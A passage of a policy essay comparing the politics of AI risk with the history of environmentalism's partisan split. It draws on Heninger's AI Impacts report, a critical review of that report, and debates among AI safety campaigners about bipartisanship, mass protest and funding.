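The heads of three leading AI laboratories signed a statement that ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many of the industry's employees later asked the government to prepare for a slowdown. Oil companies never signed a comparable statement about their own product. An AI company can lobby against a particular bill, but it cannot easily pay think tanks to deny a danger that its own chief executive has described on television. This constraint does not apply to Nvidia and other companies whose chiefs play down the danger.

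This division within the industry changes how people reject the warning. People who doubted climate change had to believe that scientists were mistaken or dishonest, but those who doubt AI risk can question the companies' motives, as Sacks and some left-wing critics both do. That argument can appeal to either party, which makes it less likely to split them but also gives both a reason to ignore the danger.

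Warnings about AI also come from both parties, from Bannon to Rice. This protects the issue from becoming partisan less than it seems to, because warnings about climate change also came from both parties for 20 years. Gingrich, who had led his party in the House, was a far more powerful ally than Bannon is now, and he changed his mind within three years. In the 1990s, the attentive conservatives in Tesler's research were ahead of liberals on climate change, just as Republicans worried more than Democrats about AI in 2021 and 2023. Early agreement shows only that politicians have not yet had to choose between the issue and their party.

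Guber's account of the 1970s explains why such agreement fails. Support for environmental laws was "far wider than it was deep". Politicians of both parties followed the public while concern was high, then returned to what their donors and activists preferred once it subsided. Support for AI regulation looks similar, since majorities in both parties want it but few voters treat AI as a priority.

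### Lessons that campaigners have drawn

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote a long report on the subject for AI Impacts, thinks environmentalists could have avoided the partisan split. In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of the report, he argues that environmentalists and climate scientists sought Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. This neglect and several badly designed bills gave fossil fuel companies the chance to ally with Republicans. Partisanship then made environmentalism less effective without making it more popular. The lesson for people working on AI risk is to build friendships in both parties early and avoid taking up unrelated causes that one party dislikes. The Future of Life Institute follows the first part of this advice with its bipartisan lists of signers.

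*A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* finds the evidence for this thin. The reviewer accepts that Gore and Clinton probably contributed to the split, but thinks Heninger shows little about what the environmental movement did wrong and never says what actions would have changed the result. Environmentalists could not have created a Republican counterpart to Gore. The reviewer suggests that a clash instead became unavoidable in the 1990s, when politicians first proposed laws that would seriously hurt fossil fuel companies. If so, AI campaigners can stay on good terms with both parties only while their demands are small.

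The reviewer's explanation fits the Clean Air Act poorly, since the act's amendments also cost industry money and still passed with large majorities. But cars and power stations could meet the act's standards and still burn fuel, whereas a limit on carbon dioxide threatened fuel sales. By the same reasoning, a law that requires safety tests should be easier to keep bipartisan than a ban on superintelligence.

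Some activists draw the opposite lesson from environmentalism and want to copy its mass marches and broad public appeal. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes their argument with colleagues who prefer to work quietly with officials and companies. It appeared shortly after OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat, purportedly from an activist. Two protest groups, Stop AI and PauseAI, condemned violence. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht fears that the public will associate serious organisations with protesters it regards as crackpots. Protesters could also give politicians an easy target. But Heninger's advice to stay close to both parties is hard to follow without voters' support, because a Republican senator who defies his president needs a reason to think his constituents will approve.

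Staying on good terms with both parties also requires more than one group of allies. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that the AI safety movement has staked too much on a single political bet. When Anthropic decided to spend on elections, only a few established groups had experienced political staff, and the largest networks then grew more influential. If conservatives decide that Anthropic is a Democratic company, they may see every group that depends on its money as Democratic too, whatever that group's own politics.

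Research on backlash might tempt Democrats to talk less about AI, as they now do about climate. Inside Climate News' *Elected Democrats Have Embraced ‘Climate Hushing’* analysed congressional press releases and found that Democrats were mentioning climate change less and talking about the cost of energy instead. The evidence is poor for some strategists' claim that talking about climate change lost the party the 2024 election. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites a Navigator survey of 5,000 voters in which swing voters counted efforts against climate change as a reason to support Harris over Trump, by 21 points, but she lost on inflation, the economy and immigration.

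A party label can therefore be harmless in elections and still block legislation when the other party holds power. But an issue that no party claims may get no legislation either. Heninger's reviewer thinks that without Gore, perhaps neither party would have supported serious action on climate change, and that much could have gone differently if he had won in 2000. AI campaigners could wait a long time if they back a bill only once both parties support it equally.
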